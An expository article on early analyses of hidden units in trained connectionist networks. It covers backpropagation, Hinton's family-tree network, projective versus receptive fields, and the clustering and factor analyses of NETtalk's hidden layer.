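# What hidden units learn: early analyses of trained connectionist networks

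## What hidden units are and why researchers wanted to read them

A connectionist network, or artificial neural network, is a system of many simple processing units that send numbers to one another along weighted connections. Psychologists and computer scientists took up these networks in the 1980s, partly as models of the mind and partly as a way to make machines learn. In the middle of that decade, a training procedure called backpropagation made it practical to train networks with hidden units, which lie between the units that take in a problem and the units that give the answer. Researchers chose the problems and the correct answers, but training determined what each hidden unit responded to, and researchers often could not tell what that was. From about 1986, some of them began to analyze trained networks to find out.

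### Units, weights and layers

Each unit has an activation, a single number that plays roughly the part of a neuron's firing rate. As Hinton (1992), in *How Neural Networks Learn from Experience*, describes it, a unit arrives at this number in two steps. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, meaning the connection's strength, and adds up the products to get its total input. It then passes the total through a fixed input-output function. The networks discussed here mostly use the logistic function, a common kind of sigmoid (an S-shaped curve):

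$$y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $x$ is the total input and $y$ the activation. A total input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, and large positive or negative totals push the activation close to 1 or 0. Each unit also has a bias, a constant added to its total input, so a unit with a large positive bias stays on unless negative input from other units turns it off.

The most common arrangement has three layers. Input units hold the raw data, hidden units take their activations from the input units, and output units take theirs from the hidden units. One of Hinton's examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It has 256 input units, one for each small patch of the image, nine hidden units, and ten output units, one for each digit. This small network has 2,394 weights, not counting the biases. All of its long-term knowledge is in those weights, while the activations last only as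 long as the current image. An analyst can therefore study the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, or the activations that particular inputs produce.

### Training by backpropagation

Paul Werbos invented back-propagation around 1974, by Hinton's account, but researchers largely ignored it for years. David Rumelhart and David Parker rediscovered it independently in the early 1980s. It became widely known through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) and a longer chapter by the same authors.

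Training starts from small random weights. The trainer presents an input, the activations pass forward layer by layer, and the trainer compares the resulting output with the correct one. Half the sum of the squared differences is the error. The aim is to change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and for this the procedure needs an error signal for every unit. At an output unit the signal comes from the difference between the correct activation and the actual one. A hidden unit has no correct activation, because the task does not supply one. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, derived its signal from the signals of the units that it feeds:

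$$\delta_j = y_j(1 - y_j)\sum_k \delta_k\, w_{kj}$$

The sum runs over every unit $k$ that receives input from hidden unit $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight on the connection from $j$ to $k$. Each receiving unit's error signal therefore contributes to the hidden unit's error signal in proportion to the weight between them. The factor in front is the slope of the logistic function, which is largest when the hidden unit's activation is 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as the activation approaches 0 or 1. Each weight then changes in proportion to the receiving unit's error signal multiplied by the sending unit's activation. The trainer repeats this cycle over all the examples, often thousands of times.

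The weights must start at random values because, if they were all equal, the hidden units would receive identical error signals and remain copies of one another. Small random differences allow the units to learn different functions, but they also mean that which unit learns which function depends partly on chance.

The training procedure uses the network's error to determine when each hidden unit should be active, which Rumelhart and colleagues describe as "deciding what these units should represent". The procedure makes no reference to meaning, and it produces no description of what the units come to represent.

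### The exclusive-or problem

The standard illustration is exclusive-or, a task with two binary inputs in which the output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network without hidden units tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, but exclusive-or requires the opposite. The inputs 00 and 11, for example, differ in both places but need the same output.

No choice of weights works. Suppose a single output unit switches on when its weighted input exceeds some threshold. It must switch on for 01 and for 10, so each of the two weights must exceed the threshold by itself. It must stay off for 00, so the threshold cannot be negative. The sum of the two weights must then also exceed the threshold, so the unit switches on for 11, where it should stay off. If the four inputs are plotted as the corners of a square, each class occupies one diagonal, and no straight line separates the two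 classes.

We can now add two hidden units. One switches on when at least one input is 1 (the OR function), and the other only when both are (the AND function).

| Input | OR unit | AND unit | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output unit receives (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (1,1) instead of the corners of the original square, and a single line can separate (1,0) from the other two points. A weight of +1 from the OR unit, a weight of −1 from the AND unit and a threshold of 0.5 are enough to draw that line.

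An activation vector lists all the hidden activations for one input. Each vector is a point in activation space, which has one axis per hidden unit. For exclusive-or, this space is a plane with three occupied points; for the digit network, it has nine dimensions and cannot be drawn. The positions of the points show which distinctions between inputs the hidden layer has kept. In the exclusive-or network, the inputs 01 and 10 share a point, so later units cannot recover the difference between them.

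This solution was worked out by hand, though, and training may produce a different one. Rumelhart and colleagues first drew an even smaller design, in which the inputs connect directly to the output and a single hidden unit, an AND detector, suppresses the output when both inputs are on. They then trained a network with the same layout. After 558 passes through the four patterns, it had solved the problem in roughly the opposite way. Its hidden unit came on only when *neither* input was on, and the direct connections shut off the output when both were. An observer who knew the task, the layout and the perfect score, and assumed the obvious design, would have described that hidden unit wrongly.

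### Local and distributed codes

Much of the early work turned on a distinction between two ways of using units to stand for things. In a local representation one unit stands for one item or property. In a distributed representation each item is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many items. Here are four animals in both kinds of code, each over four units:

| Item | Local code | Distributed code |
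|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 |
| Gibbon | 0 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Cat | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In the distributed column, the three apes share their first two units and differ in the last two. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume work that did most to set out the connectionist programme, include a chapter on what such codes can do. Its main claim is about generalisation, and its example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. If learning this fact adds 1 to the connection between each active unit and an output that stands for liking onions, the chimpanzee pattern in the table's distributed code then sends 3 more to that output. The gorilla and gibbon patterns each send 2 more, although the network was not trained on either. With the local code their contributions do not change, and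 a designer who wanted the fact to spread would have to build extra machinery for it. If later training shows that gibbons dislike onions, it lowers the connections from the two shared units, so the gorilla pattern also sends less to the output.

The last row shows a drawback. The cat pattern now sends 1 because it happens to share a unit with the chimpanzee. When the items are unrelated, this sort of spread is an error, usually called interference. Whether a distributed code helps therefore depends on whether its overlaps match real similarities.

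The other well-known claim was that distributed representations tolerate damage. Rumelhart and McClelland describe a small network that links the sight of a rose to its smell, with four units for each. Every smell unit adds up small contributions from all four sight units. If one sight unit is silenced, each smell unit still moves in the right direction, at three quarters of its former strength. In a local code, where a single unit represents gorillas, losing that unit removes the whole representation.

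They also argued that distributed codes make it easier to add new concepts. In a local scheme, a new concept requires a spare unit that already has suitable connections. Among a million units, each wired at random to ten thousand others, the chance that even one unit connects to all six units in a given set is about one in a million. A distributed scheme needs only a new pattern over the existing units. They added that distributed codes can be more precise. If each unit responds to a broad zone of possible features and the zones overlap, the combination of active units can locate a feature more exactly than the same number of narrowly tuned units could. That advantage fades when many features are present together, or when neighbouring features need very different responses.

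These arguments concern what a distributed code would offer a network that had one. The rose network's designers worked out its weights, and the overlapping patterns in the story of the apes are given in advance. Whether training with backpropagation produces such codes is a separate question, which researchers later disputed.

Hinton (1989) pointed out in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that "local" and "distributed" describe a relation between a network and some vocabulary, so the same network can count as either. In the exclusive-or network, the hidden code is local relative to the words "OR" and "AND", since each has its own unit, but distributed relative to the four input patterns, since the input 11 activates both units and the OR unit is active for three of the four inputs. A claim that a network has learned a distributed code is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which items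 the code is supposed to represent.

Hidden units can also take values between on and off. In one experiment, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to pass four input patterns through a single hidden unit, from which later layers had to recover all four. After training, one pattern turned the unit fully on, another turned it fully off, and the other two produced distinct intermediate values. A researcher who recorded only whether the unit was active would have missed half of the information it carried.

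### Why a working network was not enough

Interest in hidden units came from a larger argument about the mind. In the early 1980s, most computational accounts of learning assumed the goal was to formulate explicit rules, usually with a program that already had a good deal of built-in knowledge. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed instead that learning consists of adjusting connection strengths, which lets simple units "act as though" they knew the rules. If they were right, a network could learn from examples what a programmer had to write into a symbolic system.

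Researchers could not tell from performance alone whether a given network had done this. A network that gives correct answers may have found something equivalent to the rule, stored its training cases, or relied on some accidental regularity in the examples. Tests on new inputs help to rule out plain memorising, but they leave other possibilities open, as the two designs for exclusive-or show. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a related point from the symbolic side in 1988, arguing that the usual arguments for connectionism were coherent only if networks described how the brain implements a classical, symbol-processing architecture. Rumelhart and McClelland had presented distributed codes as one way of implementing more abstract schemes, but had insisted that the implementation brings new properties of its own. Inspecting hidden units could not have ended this disagreement, which was partly philosophical,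 but both sides were making claims about internal structure, which researchers could examine in a trained network.

Psychologists wanted to read hidden units because a network that reproduces a human ability does not explain it if nobody can say how the network does it. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that connectionist networks are neither theories of cognition nor simulations of theories, although they may help researchers develop theories.

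Researchers also wanted to read hidden units out of curiosity. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on the parity problem, in which the output must show whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, and reported that training had produced a solution they had not thought of. When they looked at one network with four inputs and four hidden units, they found that the number of hidden units that came on equalled the number of zeros in the input, wherever the zeros were.

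Different methods of analysis supported different conclusions. A single unit's weights and responses show what activates it and what it affects. Grouping activation vectors by closeness, as researchers did with NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, shows which inputs the hidden layer represents similarly. In recurrent networks, which receive their own earlier activations as part of the next input, the path through activation space shows what carries over from one step to the next. These methods describe a code but do not test whether the network's behaviour depends on it. To test that, researchers removed units and measured the resulting errors. To find out whether a code reflected the task or only one set of random starting weights, they had to train the network again from a different start and compare the results.

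## Reading the weights and responses of single units

The simplest way to find out what a hidden unit does is to look at its weights. In a small network, a unit's weights fit in one drawing. The analyst draws each incoming weight as a square whose area shows its strength, white if positive and black if negative, and lays the squares out in the same arrangement as the inputs. These drawings became known as Hinton diagrams. If the inputs are the points of an image, the white squares show where light turns the unit on and the black squares show where it turns the unit off. The pattern of input that drives a unit is its receptive field, a term from neurophysiology. The outgoing weights make up its projective field, the pattern of its effects on later units.

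An analyst can also study a unit as a physiologist studies a neuron, by presenting many inputs and recording the unit's activation for each. This is often the only practical way to study a unit deep in a network, because its incoming connections come from other hidden units whose roles are just as unclear. With either method, the analyst looks for a property shared by the inputs that strongly activate the unit and names the unit after it.

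### The family-tree network

In the ape example, a designer had supplied the overlapping patterns. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, set out to show that a network could develop suitable patterns by itself. He used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees had the same shape, so every English person had an Italian counterpart. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and the person or people related to the first in that way. When asked for Colin's aunts, for example, the network had to name both of them. The two trees gave 104 facts, using twelve relationships that ranged from father and mother to nephew and niece.

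The input had one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the twelve relationships, and each question switched on one person unit and one relationship unit. Any two people were therefore equally dissimilar in the input, which did not indicate anyone's age, nationality or relatives. Hinton chose this coding to remove every cue that might have suggested the right features.

The 24 person units fed a group of six hidden units, and the twelve relationship units fed another six. Both groups fed a central layer of twelve units, which fed six more, and these drove 24 output units, one for each possible answer. The six hidden units fed by the person units were far too few for each person to have a separate unit, so the network had to represent each person by a combination of activity across them.

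Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. By the end, it gave every correct answer an activation above 0.8 and every wrong answer one below 0.2. To make the weights easier to read, he reduced every weight by 0.2% after each update, a procedure called weight decay. A weight then stays large only if training keeps pushing it back up, so its final size indicates how much it helps to reduce the error. Without the decay, 573 passes were enough to make the error negligible.

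Because only one person unit was on at a time, the total input to each of the six hidden units was a single weight plus the unit's bias. A diagram of a hidden unit's 24 incoming weights therefore also showed how its responses to the 24 people ranked. Hinton drew the weights from the English people in one row and put each Italian counterpart directly below. Unit 1 mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, while most of the other units responded similarly to counterparts. Unit 2 encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the person's branch of the family.

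The input contained none of these properties, so the network could learn them only from the pattern of who was related to whom. They are useful because they narrow down the answer. If the question is about an old person and the relationship is "husband", the answer must also be old. Hinton called this kind of step a micro-inference. A unit in the central layer combines a feature of the person with a feature of the relationship and passes on a feature of the answer, and the same step applies to many facts.

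None of these six units encoded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He suggested that the network didn't need the first person's sex because relationships such as "aunt" and "nephew" fix the sex of the answer, whoever the question is about. One of the six relationship units encoded only the sex of the answer. He argued that if the list of relationships had included "spouse", encoding the first person's sex would have been more useful. The features in the narrow layer were therefore the ones that helped answer these particular questions, rather than a general description of the people, which would have included their sex.

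Hinton then tested the network on the four facts he had held back. He ran the whole procedure twice from different random weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. Eight answers is a small sample, but the test was difficult. In training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers and never with the correct one, so a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would have tended to avoid the correct answer. In the four test cases that Hinton displayed, the network also slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family. One would expect this error if the two families shared most of their code, as the weight diagrams suggested.

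### Symmetry, noisy signals and edges

Symmetry detection is a good task for this method because no single point in a pattern gives any information about the answer. Sejnowski, Kienker and Hinton showed in 1986 that hidden units could learn to detect several kinds of symmetry. They used a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off at random with probabilities that depend on their inputs. Boltzmann machines learn by a different procedure from backpropagation.

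A diagram of the weights can sometimes completely explain what a unit does, as in a small network that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained with backpropagation. The network had six inputs in a row and two hidden units, and its output unit had to turn on when the right half of the row mirrored the left. In each hidden unit, the weights from mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern therefore summed to zero, and a negative bias kept the hidden unit off.

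The sizes of the three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4. Each total from 0 to 7 can be made from these numbers in exactly one way, so the two sides cancelled only when the pattern was symmetrical. An asymmetrical pattern left a remainder that was positive for one hidden unit and negative for the other, because the two units had the same weights with the signs reversed. The unit with the positive remainder came on and turned the output off. Each hidden unit therefore detected half of the asymmetrical patterns, and the network indicated symmetry when neither unit was active.

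Plaut and Hinton (1987), in *Learning sets of filters using back-propagation*, used the same kind of drawing on a task modelled on speech recognition. The input was an artificial spectrogram, a grid showing the energy in six frequency bands at nine moments. Each spectrogram contained a track, buried in random noise, that either stayed level or rose at the beginning, and the network had to decide which. They first trained the network on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, but it learned to settle the difficult cases using accidents of the noise in those examples, so it did poorly on new ones. They then generated a fresh example every time, and after 250,000 examples the network chose correctly 97.8% of the time, which they thought was close to the best possible.

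The diagrams of the network's 24 hidden units were broadly readable. Units that favoured the answer "rising" had their strong weights mainly on the part of the grid where a rise would show, and together they covered all the frequencies and starting times. But no unit corresponded to one particular rise. Each covered several cases, all of which other units also covered. Plaut and Hinton called this an "ecology" of filters, in which each filter filled a gap that the others left. An analyst could describe one unit's weights in isolation but had to look at the other units to explain why the weights took that form.

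The result of their other task was harder to interpret. A network received an image of 15 by 15 points containing one straight edge and had to report the edge's orientation and distance from the centre. The information had to pass through 18 hidden units. The network learned the task almost perfectly. Many hidden units had a central region where light excited the unit and a surrounding region where light inhibited it, or the reverse, much like cells in the retina. The hidden units did not look like edge detectors, and someone who saw only the diagrams might not have guessed the network's task. Each edge activated many units, and each unit helped detect many edges.

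Elman and Zipser applied the method to recorded speech in 1988. Some hidden units in their networks matched familiar distinctions, such as vowel versus consonant, and others responded to features with no standard name in phonetics.

### Hidden units and neurons in parietal cortex

Researchers also compared hidden units with recordings from the brain. Physiologists had long described single neurons by the stimuli that drive them. Unlike the brain, a trained network had a task and connections that were completely known.

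Zipser and Andersen made one such comparison in 1988, using a problem the brain has to solve whenever the eyes move. An object's position on the retina depends on where the eyes are pointing, so reaching for the object requires information about the direction of gaze. If the eyes point 20 degrees to the left and the image falls 20 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, the object is straight ahead. People and monkeys with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain, cannot reach accurately for things they can see, which suggests that the region is involved in this calculation.

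*The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) described recordings from area 7a, part of this region, in monkeys whose heads were held still. The experimenters found the place on the retina where a flash produced the strongest response from a neuron. They then kept the flash at that place while the animal looked in nine different directions. If the neuron's response depended only on retinal position, it should not have changed.

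For most neurons it did change. The receptive field stayed at the same place on the retina, but its strength rose and fell with the direction of gaze. Andersen and Zipser modelled the firing rate $A$ as a product:

$$A = G(e_x, e_y) \times W(r_x, r_y)$$

Here $W$ is the response to a stimulus at retinal position $(r_x, r_y)$, and $G$ is a gain, or multiplier, that depends on the eye position $(e_x, e_y)$. They measured the gain for 87 neurons and found no effect in 16. In 55% of the rest, the response changed with eye position roughly like a tilted plane, rising steadily in one direction. When they included the neurons' background activity, the figure was 78%. They also checked that the neurons were not simply reacting to the shifting view of the room. They made many of the recordings in darkness except for the flash and the point the animal was watching. In another test, they used prisms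 to change the direction of gaze without moving the background on the retina, and 11 of 12 neurons showed the same effect.

A single neuron of this kind gives an ambiguous signal. Suppose it fires at up to 40 spikes a second for a flash in the middle of its receptive field. A rate of 20 could mean that the flash was in the middle and the gain was half its maximum, or that the flash was near the edge and the gain was at its maximum. Only a population of such neurons, with different receptive fields and gains, could determine the position of the flash relative to the head.

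The network learned by backpropagation to compute the position of a stimulus relative to the head from its position on the retina and the position of the eyes. The hidden units developed receptive fields on the simulated retina, and their responses varied with eye position much as the neurons' did. Zipser later wrote that he had used a more elaborate network than the task required and had not expected the hidden units to resemble neurons. By his account, the units could explain in considerable detail the properties of about half the neurons in the area.

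This result gave physiologists a possible explanation for responses that had seemed oddly mixed. One would expect neurons at an intermediate stage of the calculation to combine retinal position with eye position, and later units in the network could recover the position relative to the head from such a layer. The result is weaker evidence about how the brain learns. Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1991), in *A more biologically plausible learning rule than backpropagation*, trained networks of similar design with a different procedure and again obtained hidden units that resembled the neurons. The resemblance therefore probably comes more from the task and the layout of the network than from backpropagation. The resemblance also leaves about half of the neurons unexplained.

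### Shape from shading and the projective field

The recordings from area 7a had puzzled physiologists, but many neurons in the visual cortex seemed easy to interpret. They respond best to a line or boundary at a particular angle, and researchers commonly called them bar detectors or edge detectors. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) gave a reason to doubt those names.

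One network learned to estimate the curvature of simple surfaces from the gradual change between light and dark in shaded images, much as a person can tell a ball from a flat disc in a photograph. After training, many of its hidden units had receptive fields that closely resembled those of supposed edge and bar detectors. However, these units helped the network estimate curvature, and its task did not include reporting edges or bars.

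A unit that is excited by light along a vertical strip and inhibited by light on either side will respond to a white line on a black background. It will also respond to a smooth upright column lit from the front, because the column is brightest along the middle and darkens towards its edges. The unit's activation may be the same in both cases, and its incoming weights do not determine whether the network uses that activation as evidence of a line or of a curved surface. That depends on which later units it excites and inhibits, which is why Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a unit's function comes from its projective field as well as its receptive field.

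Hidden unit $j$ affects a later unit $k$ by adding $w_{kj}\,y_j$, the connecting weight times its own activation, to that unit's total input. The receptive field determines only $y_j$. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights and biases, their activations are equal for every input, and no one could distinguish them by recording their responses. But if one has a weight of +3 to an output for "convex" and the other a weight of −3, they push the network towards opposite answers.

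The receptive field also gives no indication of how much a unit matters. Plaut and Hinton pointed out that one can replace a hidden unit with several copies, each with the original incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weights equally among them. The network then behaves exactly as before. Ten copies would look like ten detectors in a diagram of the incoming weights, although each would have a tenth of the original's effect. Training can produce something similar by itself. Hinton noted that weight decay sometimes makes two units share one job, each with weights half as large, because the procedure penalises the sum of the squared weights and

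$$\left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac{w^2}{2} < w^2$$

Projective fields are easiest to read when they lead straight to output units, because the designer has decided what those units represent. Plaut and Hinton could sort their spectrogram filters by whether they excited the output for "rising". But in the family-tree network, the six person units feed a central layer whose units also need explaining. Even a complete drawing of a unit's receptive and projective fields doesn't show whether other units could do the same work. To find out, researchers had to remove the unit and see what changed.

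Calling a unit an "edge detector" is therefore a claim about both the input that drives it and the use that the rest of the system makes of it. Physiologists could measure the first much more easily than the second. Lehky and Sejnowski's network showed that receptive fields alone could not establish whether a neuron detects edges or estimates curvature. They did not show that neurons in the visual cortex estimate curvature, and some of those neurons may well detect edges.

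### Choosing a label

In all these studies, a person looked at a pattern of weights or responses and chose words to describe it. Hinton was aware of this problem and suggested listing the people who activate a unit instead of saying that the unit means "old". This avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means. On this view, a unit divides the people into groups, and a good set of units divides them in ways that make the facts easy to express.

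All 24 people can be listed, but more than one description can still fit a unit's responses to them. The two youngest members of each family are also its only unmarried members, so a unit that singled them out could be detecting either young people or unmarried people. Hinton's generation unit is not ambiguous in this way because it also separates the two older generations, all of whom are married. An analyst who had looked only at the inputs that drove the unit to one extreme would have missed that. With images or speech, no one can list every possible input, so a unit's label is based on a sample and is a guess about how the unit would respond to other inputs.

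Many units had no obvious label. Hinton identifies a clear feature for three of the six person units, and says of most of the others only that they ignore nationality. The hidden units in the edge network could be interpreted only as a group. One later explanation for such mixed units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Published accounts focus on the units that researchers could name, so readers may think the other units were easier to interpret than they were.

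Modern networks have too many units to inspect by hand, so researchers often use a language model to write a short label for each one. They then need a way to score the labels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scoring methods in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They made large changes to the data that record which inputs contain a given concept, which should have changed a label's score. With many of the commonly used methods, the score stayed the same.

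Suppose a neuron responds to dogs and nothing else. If a method for scoring labels checks only whether the inputs that activate the neuron fit the label, "animal" will score as well as "dog", because every dog is an animal. If it checks only whether inputs that fit the label activate the neuron, "poodle" will score just as well. Catching labels that are too broad or too narrow requires both checks, so a high score from only one is weak evidence that the label is right.

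## Clustering activation patterns in NETtalk

Labelling hidden units one at a time is slow in a network with dozens of them, and it misses whatever several units represent together. Some researchers therefore compared whole activation vectors, which they could do without knowing what any single unit represented. The best-known early example is the analysis of NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes the network and the findings from its hidden layer.

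### A network that learned to read aloud

English spelling is only partly regular. The letter *a* is long in "gave", "brave" and most other words ending in "-ave", but not in "have". Commercial speech synthesisers of the time combined pronunciation rules with a large table of exceptions. NETtalk started with neither and had to learn regular and irregular pronunciations from examples.

The input was a window of seven letters, and the task was to give the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle letter. The three letters on either side supplied context. Each position in the window had 29 units, 26 for the letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, which makes 203 input units. These fed 80 hidden units, which fed 26 output units. The text moved through the window one letter at a time. For "phone", the correct outputs were /f/, nothing, /o/, /n/, nothing, because the *h*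 and the *e* have no sounds of their own.

NETtalk represented letters with a local code, using one unit per letter at each position, and phonemes with a distributed code. Twenty-one output units mostly stood for articulatory features, which describe how a speaker makes a sound. The code for /b/ switched on the units for "voiced" (the vocal cords vibrate), "labial" (made with the lips) and "stop" (the mouth briefly blocks the air). The code for /p/ was the same without "voiced". The other five output units marked stress and syllable boundaries. The network's output rarely matched any code exactly, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg took its answer to be the phoneme whose code made the smallest angle with the output vector.

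Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network they analyzed on the 1,000 most common words in a pocket dictionary until it got 95% of the phonemes right. A network without hidden units levelled off at 82% on the same words. A larger version with 120 hidden units reached 98%, and then got 77% of the phonemes right on all 20,012 words in the dictionary without further training.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg also argued that the network was too small to have memorized the dictionary. Their damage experiments suggested that each weight needed only about four bits of precision, so the 80-unit network could store about 80,000 bits, while the dictionary needed nearly 2,000,000. This argument is weaker for the network they analyzed, because at the dictionary's average rate, 1,000 words take up about 100,000 bits, not much more than the network could hold. The larger network's score on the full dictionary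 is better evidence that training had picked up regularities in English spelling.

### From activations to 79 averages

Sejnowski and Rosenberg recorded the hidden activations for every letter of every training word. On average, about 16 of the 80 hidden units (20%) were highly active for a given input, and most of the others had little or no activity. One unit responded only to vowels, and a few others had similarly clear roles, but most took part in more than one regularity.

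Sejnowski and Rosenberg suspected that the hidden layer was organised mainly by letter-to-sound pairs, such as *c* pronounced /k/ and *c* pronounced /s/. The training words contained 79 of these pairs. For each pair, they averaged the activation vectors from all its occurrences, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. They then used hierarchical clustering to find which vectors lay close together.

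### How hierarchical clustering builds a tree

Hierarchical clustering starts with every vector in a group of its own. It merges the two closest groups, measures the distances again, and repeats until only one group remains. The distance here is Euclidean, the ordinary straight-line distance extended to any number of axes:

$$d(u, v) = \sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

An invented example with three hidden units and four sounds is small enough to work by hand:

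| Sound | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| e | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| p | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The vectors for a and e differ by 0.1 on every unit, so their distance is $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01}$, or about 0.17. This is the smallest of the six distances, so a and e merge first. The next smallest distance is between p and b, at $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09}$, or about 0.33, and they merge second.

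Two groups now remain, with four distances between their members: 0.98 (e to b), 1.01 (e to p), 1.07 (a to b) and 1.14 (a to p). The analyst has to choose how to combine these into one number. Sejnowski and Rosenberg used complete linkage, which takes the largest distance, so the last merge is at 1.14. Single linkage takes the smallest, 0.98, and average linkage takes the mean, 1.05. All three rules merge the same groups in this example, but with less tidy data the choice can change which groups merge.

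The result is drawn as a tree in which the height of each join shows the distance at which two groups merged. Clustering always produces a tree, even from random numbers, and 79 vectors always take 78 merges. Here the last join is more than three times as high as the one before, so the division into vowels and consonants is clear. If the last three joins had come at 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1, the tree would still have had two main branches, but the division between them would have meant little.

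### What the NETtalk tree showed

In the tree for NETtalk, the vowels and consonants separated completely. Among the vowels, the letter was the next most important influence, so pairs in which the same letter made different sounds tended to be close together. The consonants' grouping was mixed and depended more on how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg obtained much the same hierarchy from three networks with different starting weights.

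The required outputs already distinguished vowels from consonants, so the network did not discover the distinction by itself. Every vowel's code included a unit for the height of the tongue, which the codes for ordinary consonants lacked. The stress units also differed between the two classes, coding a level of stress for vowels and an arrow pointing towards the stressed syllable for other letters. Backpropagation therefore had to make the hidden layer send different signals for vowels and consonants. The output codes made it likely, though not certain, that this would be the largest division in the tree.

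Similar consonants also had similar target codes. The codes for /p/ and /b/ differed by a single articulatory unit, so nearly the same hidden pattern could produce both.

The layout of the input may explain why the vowels grouped by letter. Whenever the middle letter is *a*, the same input unit contributes the same amount to a given hidden unit's total input, whether the correct sound is that of "gave" or "have". Only the surrounding letters can make the two hidden patterns differ, so some grouping by letter would be unsurprising in any network of this design. The output codes cannot explain the grouping, since they contained no information about spelling.

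### Taking the articulatory features away

One way to test the influence of the output codes is to train a network without articulatory features, as Rosenberg (1987) did in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*. Each of the 55 phonemes had its own output unit, so every phoneme's code was equally different from every other's, like the input codes for people in Hinton's family-tree network. If similar sounds still produced similar hidden patterns, similarities among the output codes could not be the reason.

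Rosenberg trained a network with 80 hidden units on most of the dictionary. (His paper gives the number of words as 11,000 in one place and 16,000 in another. The larger figure fits his total of 160,000 presentations in ten passes.) He then recorded the hidden activations for 1,000 words outside the training set, on which the network got 90% of the phonemes right. He averaged the activations for each of 48 phonemes, leaving out the network's mistakes, and measured how similar the averages were by their correlation.

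Vowels and consonants again formed the two main branches, with two exceptions, but the divisions within the branches were nearly the reverse of those in the first study. The vowels now grouped by how a speaker makes them. Front vowels, such as those in "beat" and "bit", separated from back vowels, such as those in "boot" and "book", and each group then divided by tongue height. The consonants grouped mainly by letter. The first sounds of "thin", "this", "chin" and "shin" joined that of "test", apparently because the letter *t* can stand for all of them.

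The change in the consonants would make sense if the articulatory codes had grouped similar consonants together in the first network. But the two studies do not isolate the effect of the output codes, because Rosenberg also changed the training words, the distance measure and the averaging. He averaged over all the letters that could spell a phoneme, so his tree had no separate entries for the different sounds of one vowel letter. The studies do show that vowels and consonants can separate without articulatory features in the targets, and that the finer branches depend on the experimenter's choices.

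### The factor analysis and the spelling of vowels

Rosenberg checked the vowel branch with factor analysis, which tries to explain the correlations among many measurements with a few underlying factors. He analyzed ten simple vowels, leaving out diphthongs such as the one in "bite", in which the tongue moves during the sound. Three factors accounted for 68% of the variance. The first was strongest for low vowels, such as those in "father" and "bat", the second for the back vowels of "boot" and "book", and the third for the front vowels of "beat" and "bit".

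He then used the three factors to predict the textbook values for each vowel's height and place of articulation, meaning how far forward or back in the mouth it is made. The predicted and actual values correlated at 0.96 for both. Fitting three factors to only ten vowels inflates the correlation. Three sets of random numbers would explain about a third of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.6. Still, 0.96 is well above that, and Rosenberg's significance tests supported the result.

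If nobody had told the network how vowels are made, where did this structure come from? Rosenberg went back to the dictionary and counted how often each letter spelled each vowel. Five of the ten vowels show the pattern (percentages, rounded):

| Vowel in | a | e | i | o | u | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beat | 0 | 35 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 39 |
| bit | 2 | 18 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| boot | 0 | 4 | 0 | 46 | 51 | 0 |
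| book | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| bat | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

English tends to spell similar vowels with similar letters. The high front vowels in "beat" and "bit" share the letters *e*, *i* and *y*, and the high back vowels in "boot" and "book" share *o* and *u*. A network that learned which letters go with which vowels would therefore roughly group vowels by tongue position, even if it had no information about the tongue.

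Rosenberg repeated the factor analysis on these spelling percentages alone. The correlation was 0.95 for place of articulation but only 0.79 for height, and the second result was not statistically significant. The height correlation came from fitting four factors to ten vowels, where random numbers would give a correlation of about 0.67. Spelling therefore accounts well for the front-to-back arrangement and less well for height. Rosenberg suggested that height might depend on several letters at once, which the network could use but which his table of single letters did not capture.

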